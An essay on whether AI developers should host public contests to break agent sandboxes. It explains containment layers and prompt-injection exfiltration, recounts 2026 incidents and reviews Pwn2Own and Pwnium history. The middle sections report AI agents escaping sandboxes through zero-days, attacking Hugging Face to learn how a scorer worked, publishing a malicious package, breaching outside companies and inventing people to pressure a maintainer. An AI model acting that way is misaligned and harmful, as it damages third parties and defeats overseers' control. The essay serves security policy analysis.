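# Should AI Developers Host Public Prize Competitions to Break Agent Containment?

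## What a containment contest is and what the alternatives are

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by itself. It reads files, writes and runs programs, and acts on the results. Nobody can check every program before it runs, so developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run agents' code inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from other machines, data and networks. Security engineers call the technical limits that enforce this isolation "containment", and they call crossing one an "escape".

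A developer can test its sandbox through a public contest, publishing rules and offering prize money to anyone who can break out. Or it can assign the testing to its own staff, contractors, or a few outsiders who agree to keep the work confidential. The model for public contests is Pwn2Own, a long-running competition that pays hackers for breaking into fully patched commercial products. The choice between public and private testing became more pressing in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That August, the cloud company Vercel (2026) announced a *$1 million hacker challenge* for anyone who could escape the sandbox it sells.

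### The layers around a coding agent

In a routine job, a programmer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page fails for customers in Canada. The agent reads the shop's repository (the folder holding its code and change history), downloads a software package the tests need, edits two files and runs the tests. All of these steps are useful, and nearly all involve code or text the programmer has never looked at.

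A container is the lightest way to isolate the agent. It gives the agent's programs their own view of the files and running processes. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that a container still shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine underneath. A flaw in that kernel may therefore let a program out. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code inside it (the guest) has to get through the virtual machine as well to reach the physical machine (the host). Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available. But when Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, corporate customers found that their security software could no longer monitor the agent.

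Neither of these layers controls what the code can reach over the network. Suppose someone has planted a line in the shop's repository telling any agent that reads it to upload customer records. If outbound traffic is unrestricted, the agent's program can send the records without breaking out of anything. This is why Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences." Cutting off the network completely would solve this, but the agent has to fetch packages and call a model, so the usual arrangement is a list of permitted destinations. In Vercel's design, a firewall on the host enforces the list from outside the microVM, where the agent's code can't switch it off. The firewall also adds passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so these credentials never enter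 the sandbox.

The last layer is human approval. The agent's software can pause before a risky step, such as deleting a folder, and ask the programmer for permission, but people soon stop reading these prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an approval rate of roughly 93 percent in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. For the second article, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm, which swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent of the time after fifty or more prompts. These results may overstate the problem, because the testers had little to lose on code that wasn't theirs and Anthropic was arguing for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even with generous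 allowance for both, a permission prompt is a weak barrier against an agent that asks often.

### What a test can show

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by whether they start with a user who asks for something harmful, a model that does harm nobody asked for, or an outside attacker. Sorting by what a result would show is more useful for choosing between tests.

A test can show whether the boundary holds against an attacker. The tester starts with hostile code already running in the sandbox and tries to reach the host, another customer's sandbox or a forbidden network destination. Vercel assumes this starting point, including an attacker who fully controls the guest's kernel. The agent hardly matters in this test, since a person could have written the code. The result is also fairly clear, because one working escape proves that the boundary has a hole, which the owner can then close.

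A behavioural attack, by contrast, persuades the agent to misuse access it already has. The standard form is prompt injection, as with the line planted in the shop's repository, and it can work even if the sandbox is flawless. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent out credentials from the employee's machine. Results for these attacks are reported as success rates. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after a hundred adaptive attempts. Training can lower these rates, but Anthropic does not expect them ever to reach zero.

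An agent may also try to escape without being prompted. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that agents inside OpenAI's training and testing systems, with no attacker directing them, began looking for a way onto the open internet around April 2026 and had found one by late May. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident on OpenAI's premises. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months.

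An escape contest directly tests only whether the boundary holds. The entrants are people trying to get out. Some of them use AI models, but telling a model to attack a sandbox shows what it can do, not what it would do unasked. Organisers also tend to exclude behavioural attacks. Trend Micro, the security company behind Pwn2Own, requires entries against coding agents to act outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. Its rules exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions) that cross no security boundary, and prompts that coerce a model into malicious actions.

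OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting zero-days (vulnerabilities for which the maker has no fix yet) in ordinary commercial software. An escape contest pays people to find flaws like these. Finding them earlier would have made it harder for the agents to leave, though it wouldn't have changed their interest in leaving. It's difficult to say how much harder, because thousands of agents took part in that incident, and people in a two-week contest might not search as thoroughly as they did.

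Some failures do not fit these descriptions neatly. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that files could leave Claude Cowork for a destination that the network rules allowed. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. Whether a finding like that wins a prize depends on how the organiser words the contest rules.

### Forms of testing, and who hosts them

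Five forms of testing come up repeatedly in this debate.

- A public contest runs for a limited time, with published rules and prizes, and outsiders may enter. "Public" can still be selective: for its October 2026 contest Trend Micro admitted people who had already earned at least $15,000 in bounties from it, plus up to ten others at its discretion.
- A standing bounty is an open-ended offer to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March with *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*. It covers attacks that hijack a user's agent, provided they work at least half the time, and leaves jailbreaks out.
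- In a capture the flag competition, or CTF, entrants prove a break-in by retrieving a secret that the organiser has planted. Scoring is simple and no customer's data need be at risk. The catch is that a target built for the game may differ from the system in daily use.
- An invited event restricts the attack to people whom the organiser has picked. Gray Swan runs private arenas of this type for AI labs, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Some of the models there have no guardrails, whereas everything on the company's public platform does.
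- Private red teaming is attack testing by staff, contractors or invited outsiders, usually under confidentiality. Before Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking it. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 percent to 7.

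These categories overlap. Vercel's challenge was technically a bounty programme with a closing date, run through the bounty platform HackerOne. A programme can also change type. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a bounty for jailbreaks related to biological weapons risks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*).

The choice of host also matters. A developer that hosts its own contest controls the target and can fix what entrants find, but it also judges its own product. A third party removes that conflict of interest. Trend Micro, for example, decides what counts as a success, passes the details to the affected companies and keeps ownership of the winning exploits. Gray Swan is also a third party, although developers fund its prizes: Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 on offer in its October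 2026 contest on prompt injection. Leading developers therefore already pay the public to attack how their agents behave, but whether they should also pay the public to attack the containment around those agents is still disputed.

Vercel is another kind of host, an infrastructure supplier that rents out sandboxes for other companies' agents. Its contest tested those sandboxes, so a developer that rents one gets some of the benefit for free. But the developer learns nothing about the parts it has added itself, which in Anthropic's experience are the parts to worry about. The standard isolation software in Anthropic's products held up, after years of attacks that began before agents existed, but the network proxy Anthropic had written itself did not.

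### Arguments for and against a public contest

The most familiar argument for opening the test to everyone is that outsiders look where staff do not. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a careful lab's system does cause harm, the cause will presumably be something the lab's own tests missed, so the lab should pay other people to look. Anthropic's record offers some support. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had consented to anything, and Anthropic lists them among the risks it missed. An open contest can also attract skilled people from unexpected backgrounds. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the targets then were chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt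 Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Probably even fewer can break a microVM.

A public contest also produces evidence that customers, regulators and rival developers can see. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* that the company promised to publish what broke, who found it and what it fixed, whatever the outcome. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, on verifying the sandbox "in the open". Private tests can also lead to published figures, as Apollo's did, but the developer decides afterwards which figures to release. A promise to publish is more credible when the developer makes it before anyone knows the result.

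Timing is another argument for a contest. If a hole exists, someone will eventually look for it, and Vercel argues that it is better for this to happen "on our own schedule, not an attacker's." During a contest, engineers are on call and people who find holes have a reason to report them. Vercel adds that defenders' head start will not last, which is a reason to test soon, whether through a contest or privately.

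On the other hand, a contest generates escape techniques, and publishing them can hurt people who had no part in it. Vercel's sandbox is built on Firecracker, a microVM system that other companies can use for their own agents. A write-up that helps one company fix its sandbox may also help an intruder attack another that is slow to update. But Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* warns that when labs insist on private submissions, a bounty can end up paying people not to publish problems they would have looked for anyway.

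Engineers who would otherwise be fixing problems also have to triage the entries, checking which reports are real, new and serious. Rethink Priorities counts the organisers' lost time among the most significant downsides of bounties. The hosts' rules suggest that they take this burden seriously. Vercel gave itself a month after a two-week contest to finish triage and refused to pay for any report without a live demonstration, and Trend Micro stops taking registrations at eighty.

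If nobody breaks a sandbox in a contest, people may conclude that it is more secure than the contest shows. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the classic version of this argument in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998). He cites FEAL, an encryption method whose designers offered a prize in the 1980s to anyone who could read an encrypted file. Nobody won, but cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly. Schneier also argues that prizes are a weak incentive, because at $125 an hour, $10,000 covers only about two weeks of a competent analyst's time, and the analyst may not win it. He objects to treating contests as proof of strength but allows that a well-designed one can yield useful information, so his objection applies most to a developer that intends to advertise the result.

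The remaining worry is that the developer pays to train people who could later attack it. Even entrants who don't win come away knowing the sandbox far better. Those who succeed may not report it. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier on the cypherpunks mailing list, predicted that some able entrants would keep quiet until the product shipped and the rewards were larger. Gray Swan deliberately teaches newcomers, with beginners' challenges and training certificates, because it needs more testers than it can find. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. Some of these people will go on to work in defence, and a determined attacker could learn much of this by renting a sandbox as an ordinary customer. Nobody seems to have measured how much a contest adds to what attackers could learn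 without one.

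## The agent containment failures of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during private tests of how well the models could hack. Vercel launched its public challenge in response. Whether a contest is a good response depends on what went wrong, and the causes differed between incidents.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

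OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package server. OpenAI hosted the server internally, and it could reach the internet. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had used a zero-day in the server to get online.

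*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Out of tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, they found roughly 1,200 leaving messages for one another on the package server. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

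The trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

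According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several internal services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already exposed online.

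OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed the forbidden access and some of the messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were online again through a different flaw.

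Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, when it was following up an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes.

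### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have had internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes three cases. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers. The models were playing capture the flag, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

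The damage varied by model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
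- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these cases dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

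Anthropic has also changed its mind about why the models behaved this way. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to think everything around them was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

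Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta did not name the victim, and it is unclear how long the breach went unnoticed. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning its sandboxing, its ability to detect such activity and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

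OpenAI also had a case at Irregular. Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had reported its own findings to Irregular. Irregular's environments had therefore exposed outsiders to models from three competing developers.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody noticed the models leaving the simulation. They did so in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of intended attacks, which makes a real one hard to pick out. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, the one whose invented company name matched a real domain. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which three scenarios had a live connection. If Anthropic is right, checking company names more carefully would have prevented only some of the harm.

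### Which cases were sandbox escapes

News coverage tended to treat all of this as one phenomenon. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) appeared under a headline about agents that had "gone rogue", and "sandbox escape" became a common label for every case. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident was not a sandbox escape. Irregular has an interest in the milder description, but it is right, because someone had left out the boundary between the models and the internet in its environments. That doesn't excuse the models' breaking into other people's systems once they were online.

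In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped by defeating OpenAI's restriction on their network access. On 9 July, two agents also separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container onto the machine running it, then became administrators of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a smaller case, which OpenAI had described a day earlier, in which a model awaiting release left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

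In a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, agents misused internet access that AISI had deliberately given them so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute says that no model escaped its sandbox.

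### Would a public contest have found these faults?

If OpenAI had held a contest in the spring of 2026 with prizes for breaking the sandbox that its customers' agents use, entrants would almost certainly have missed the route that agents later took to reach Hugging Face. Those agents left from a research environment that customers could not access, through a supplier's server that OpenAI ran for its own use.

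A broader contest might have done better. OpenAI could have built a copy of the research environment for entrants, including the package server, or a third party such as Trend Micro could have made Artifactory a target. Artifactory is commercial software, so outsiders can examine it without OpenAI's help. The agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in it between 26 June and 13 July. Skilled people with a cash incentive would probably have found some flaws too, though not necessarily the same ones.

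It is less clear that this would have kept the agents in. OpenAI found and closed one set of holes in early July, but the agents were back online a day after the tests restarted. Removing a few flaws from a complicated server may delay such persistent attackers only briefly. After 20 July, OpenAI took the more drastic steps of removing Artifactory from that environment, initially blocking all outgoing traffic, and requiring every workload there to run in a microVM. It could have made all of these changes without waiting for anyone to win a prize.

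The other boundaries that OpenAI's agents crossed are closer to what a contest tests. If the product used the same kind of sandbox, an entrant might have found the weakness that gave two agents control of the surrounding virtual machine. Fixing that weakness would not have protected Hugging Face, because other agents had got online a day earlier without using it. The container breakout on 19 July relied on a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Pwn2Own-style contests use fully patched targets to exclude such flaws, and the remedy for them is to install updates faster.

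In the cases at Irregular, a contest on Claude's or Muse Spark's product sandbox would not have revealed that the testing company had left an internet connection open. If Irregular had opened its test environment to the public, the first entrant to try a web address would have found the fault, but so would an engineer running the same check before the test began. Finding it did not take the rare skill that would justify prize money. Anthropic lists validating every internet path in advance among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

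Contestants would have had no containment flaw to find in AISI's case, because the network was open on purpose. The institute plans to narrow internet access, monitor tests while they run and improve its checks that the tasks can be solved as intended.

So a contest on the product's sandbox would probably not have prevented any of the break-ins that the three companies disclosed. A little evidence even suggests that commercial sandboxes were among the stronger defenses. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent took over an application hosted on Modal, a cloud company that runs other people's code. The application's owner had left it open to anyone. Modal says its isolation held, and OpenAI's account is consistent with that. The standard isolation software in Anthropic's products had also held up.

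I would still be careful about treating the failures of summer 2026 as a case against contests. The agents took the easiest way out, which was a package server or an open connection. As developers close those routes, escape attempts shift to the remaining barriers. OpenAI now uses microVMs for work it previously ran in containers, so a microVM flaw would matter more to it than it did in June. Public contests are reasonably well suited to finding such flaws.

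### What the incidents show about private testing

All of these failures happened in private tests, and several happened because the testers had removed protections they already had. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI also found afterwards that giving the model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The testers had a good reason to leave out some filters, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, but the alarm would not have interfered with the measurement in that way.

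The companies running private tests were also slow to notice their own mistakes. Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own. Anthropic looked for open connections only after reading about OpenAI. Anthropic's findings then prompted the review at Irregular that led to OpenAI's second case. Each time, a disclosure led to the discovery of a problem that routine checks had missed, which is one reason to publish results from any kind of test.

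The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unusually open for the industry. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, saw about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning intact, and report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover whether its safeguards worked or whether its repairs were adequate. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that they can't rule out deception by the model, which had taken part in the attack.

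Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the rebuilt environment would contain agents. The company says it is using its own models to automate attacks on its isolation. This may well be a more demanding test than two weeks of human effort, but outsiders can't see the results. A public contest could give them some evidence if the target included the package servers and other shared services the agents can reach.

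## Earlier contests on browser, virtual machine and kernel isolation

Contests have offered outsiders prize money for breaking software isolation since 2007, long before anyone needed to contain an AI agent. Web browsers run code from strangers on nearly every page they load, and cloud companies run code from competing customers on the same physical machine. Both depend on barriers much like those around a coding agent. There is therefore a long record of what contest organisers paid, what they got in return and which rules caused trouble.

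### How Pwn2Own works

The first Pwn2Own was a small contest at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. The organisers planned to set out two MacBook Pros with the latest updates and default settings, and eWeek reported beforehand that the first attendees to take control of the laptops could keep them. Dino Dai Zovi, a researcher from New York, won with a zero-day in Apple's QuickTime media player. For the next year, eWeek reported, the organisers planned to use three laptops with different operating systems, and entrants had to prove a break-in by retrieving planted files, as in CTF. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own* puts the early prizes at $10,000. Threatpost's *Why Pwn2Own Is What's Right With Security* notes that some people in the industry dismissed the contest as a publicity stunt.

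The contest is much more formal now. Its organiser is the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme now owned by Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities all year round and reports them to the software's makers. Under the Zero Day Initiative rules for the May 2025 contest in Berlin, an entry went through these steps:

1. The entrant registered at least a week ahead and named each target they meant to attack. During registration ZDI told them the exact versions and settings.
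2. ZDI drew the order of attempts at random. The first entrant to break a target won its full prize, which normally closed that target to everyone else.
3. Each entrant had three attempts of ten minutes, all within half an hour. The target ran fully patched software in its default configuration. The exploit had to start from a single command and finish without human help.
4. A winner immediately gave ZDI the working exploit and a paper explaining every vulnerability it used. ZDI could pay less if the maker already knew about one of them.
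5. ZDI passed the details privately to the maker.

The maker then has 90 days to release a fix before ZDI makes the vulnerability public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* gives the same deadline for the 2026 contest.

Despite the ten-minute limit, entrants often spend hundreds of hours preparing an exploit that runs in 30 seconds, according to Childs (2017), writing for ZDI in *Pwn2Own*. Because entrants do this work before the contest, the format suits software that anyone can buy or download and study at home better than it suits a developer's private research environment.

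Entrants who prepare exploits in advance also risk wasting their work. In 2017, several makers released patches the day before the contest, and a number of entrants immediately withdrew. Gorenc (2017), in *Pwn2Own 2017*, counts five more withdrawals over the following three days, along with two disqualifications and three failed attempts. He adds that teams have sometimes reported flaws to makers before a contest, hoping to ruin a rival's exploit. This hurts the rival but benefits users, because the maker learns of the flaw sooner.

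### Harder targets, bigger prizes

In 2007, one flaw in QuickTime was enough to win. By 2016, Childs writes, a winning attack on Google's Chrome browser required four flaws in products from three companies. Much of the difference comes from the sandbox. A modern browser handles web pages in a process, called the renderer, that has very little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the renderer needs at least one more flaw to get out of it.

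The Zero Day Initiative added virtual machines to Pwn2Own in 2016, and entrants escaped from one twice the following year. In one of those entries, a team from 360 Security got from a browser inside the virtual machine to the host, which no one had done at Pwn2Own before. The team won $105,000 for the three flaws it used (Zero Day Initiative, 2017). By 2025, the targets also included containers and Firecracker, the microVM system underneath Vercel's sandbox.

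The 2025 Berlin contest was also the first Pwn2Own with an AI category, which Childs (2025) presented that February in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*. The category's targets were programs that AI systems run on, such as databases and model servers. None was an agent, but coding agents became targets a year later.

The prizes for escaping isolation in Berlin varied a great deal:

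| Target | Barrier to escape | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Container | $30,000 |
| Oracle VirtualBox | Virtual machine | $40,000 |
| containerd, Docker Desktop | Container | $60,000 each |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | $70,000 |
| VMware Workstation | Virtual machine | $80,000 |
| Mozilla Firefox, Apple Safari | Browser sandbox | $100,000 each |
| Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge | Browser sandbox | $150,000 each |
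| VMware ESXi | Virtual machine | $150,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | Virtual machine | $250,000 |

The prизes do not rank the targets by difficulty, because they also reflect how many people use a product and how much the organiser wants to see it attacked. Firecracker's designers kept it small to leave attackers little to work with, but its prize was lower than VMware Workstation's.

ZDI's total payouts have grown. It paid $833,000 for 51 zero-days in 2017, $1,078,750 for 28 in Berlin in 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*) and $1,298,250 for 47 in Berlin in 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The average per flaw was roughly $16,000 in 2017, $39,000 in 2025 and $28,000 in 2026. The rise up to 2025 is consistent with the targets getting harder, but the targets also changed from year to year, so these averages are only a rough guide.

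A few teams win much of the prize money. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2025, STAR Labs won $320,000, nearly 30 percent of the total. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports that the seven zero-days in the AI category earned $140,000 in total. Two entrants also broke into Firefox's renderer, which paid $50,000, but neither escaped the sandbox, which would have paid $100,000. Mozilla released fixes the same day.

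### The 2012 dispute over sandbox escapes

In 2012 Google and the organisers of Pwn2Own disagreed over whether a winner could keep the escape secret. Google had planned to sponsor extra rewards for attacks on Chrome, as it had the year before, but withdrew just over a week before the contest. Google's *Pwnium* (2012) says it withdrew because entrants could win without showing software makers their full exploits, or even all the flaws they had used.

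The organisers rejected this. Kerner, in *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*, quotes Aaron Portnoy of HP TippingPoint, which ran the contest at the time, as saying that makers always received full details of the vulnerabilities discovered there. Both sides may have been right, since entrants could disclose the flaw they used to compromise the browser without revealing how they escaped its sandbox. *Chrome succumbs to Pwn2Own contest hack*, published by TechCentral.ie, describes Google's objection more narrowly, as applying to sandbox escapes that entrants did not have to disclose.

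ZDI justified the rule by arguing that even the top prize of $60,000 was too little to draw out a rare sandbox escape, as CIO's *Google scrubs Pwnium hack contest* recounts. It predicted that a full exploit of this kind against Chrome would "never see the light of day at CanSecWest." If the prize was too small, requiring escapes would only have kept people away.

Google tested the prediction by running its own contest, Pwnium, at the same conference, with up to $1 million in total prizes. An exploit earned $60,000 if it used only flaws in Chrome, $40,000 if it combined a Chrome flaw with flaws in other software, and $20,000 if it needed no Chrome flaw. More than one person could win each prize. In return, entrants had to give Google the whole exploit before showing it to anyone else. Google wanted complete exploits so it could study how the parts worked together and strengthen the sandbox,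 which it couldn't do as well from reports of single flaws.

Two people won $60,000 each within days. Dark Reading's *IE Falls In Pwn2Own* (2012) names Sergey Glazunov, who had been finding Chrome flaws for years, as the winner on the opening day. The other winner used the pseudonym Pinkie Pie. Evans and McCoy write in *Pwnium* (2012) that Google updated Chrome less than 24 hours after each report and then added further defences based on the exploits.

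Meanwhile, the French company VUPEN also broke Chrome at Pwn2Own. VUPEN's business was selling exploits to governments, and it kept its sandbox escape for them. "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," said its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, whom the EFF, a digital rights group, quotes from *Forbes*. According to the same article, attacks on popular browsers were selling for well over $100,000 at the time.

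VUPEN disclosed very little of value in return for its $60,000 prize. Chris Evans of Chrome's security team pointed out in *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012) that one of the flaws VUPEN used was in Adobe's Flash Player and that Adobe had already fixed it in the next version. The flaw was therefore about to become worthless. Evans proposed that future contests require full exploits, including the sandbox escape, and refuse to pay for flaws that the software's maker has already fixed in a development version.

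Google was right that $60,000 could buy a full escape from some people, but ZDI was also right that it couldn't buy one from everybody. One company that refused was selling to customers who didn't want the flaw fixed. A developer that offers a prize for escaping an agent's sandbox should likewise expect it to attract people who would like the flaw fixed anyway much more than people who already have a regular customer.

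### What became of Pwnium

The dispute ended within a year, largely on Google's terms. Evans (2013) announced in *Show off Your Security Skills* that Google had worked with ZDI on new rules for Pwn2Own and would pay part of the winnings. *Pwn2Own and Pwnium 3 Details Announced*, in Linux Magazine, lists the increased Chrome prize of $100,000. A team from MWR Labs won it with one flaw in Chrome and another in the Windows kernel. Evans (2013) reports in *Pwnium 3 and Pwn2Own Results* that Google fixed the Chrome flaw within 24 hours and that Microsoft learned of the kernel flaw because of the new rules. Brewster reports in *Post-PWN2OWN* that even VUPEN disclosed everything to the software makers that year.

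At the second Pwnium, in Kuala Lumpur in October 2012, Pinkie Pie won another $60,000 with an exploit that relied entirely on flaws in Chrome (Google, *Pwnium 2*, 2012). In 2013 Google moved the contest to Chrome OS, its laptop operating system, and offered up to $3.14159 million. Nobody produced a complete exploit, but Google paid Pinkie Pie $40,000 for a partial one. Evans thanked him for submitting it at the deadline rather than keeping the flaws until he had a full chain.

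Google paid out far less than it advertised. It awarded 12 percent of the maximum at the first Pwnium and just over 1 percent in 2013.

Google ended the contest in 2015 and moved the prizes into its standing bounty, with a top reward of $50,000 available all year. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, gave several reasons, of which the most important here is hoarding. Anyone who found a prize-worthy chain of flaws would very likely hold it back until the next contest, leaving users exposed and risking someone else finding the same flaw. An anonymous commenter on Evans's blog had predicted this in 2012, pointing out that nobody would send a sandbox escape to the regular bounty for about $3,000 when a contest paid $60,000. Entrants also had to attend in person in March with a finished exploit, which kept some people out.

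Researchers are more likely to hoard vulnerabilities when a contest recurs on a known date and pays far more than the bounty that runs between contests. A one-off contest at short notice, or a standing bounty that pays as much as the contest, gives them less reason to wait. Google chose a standing bounty and has since raised it. The top Chrome reward reached $250,000, according to Google (2025).

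### Google's programmes for the Linux kernel

In 2020 Google started paying for attacks on the Linux kernel that containers share, through a programme called kCTF. An entrant connects to a cluster of machines that Google set up for the purpose, gains full control and reads a secret flag (Google, 2021).

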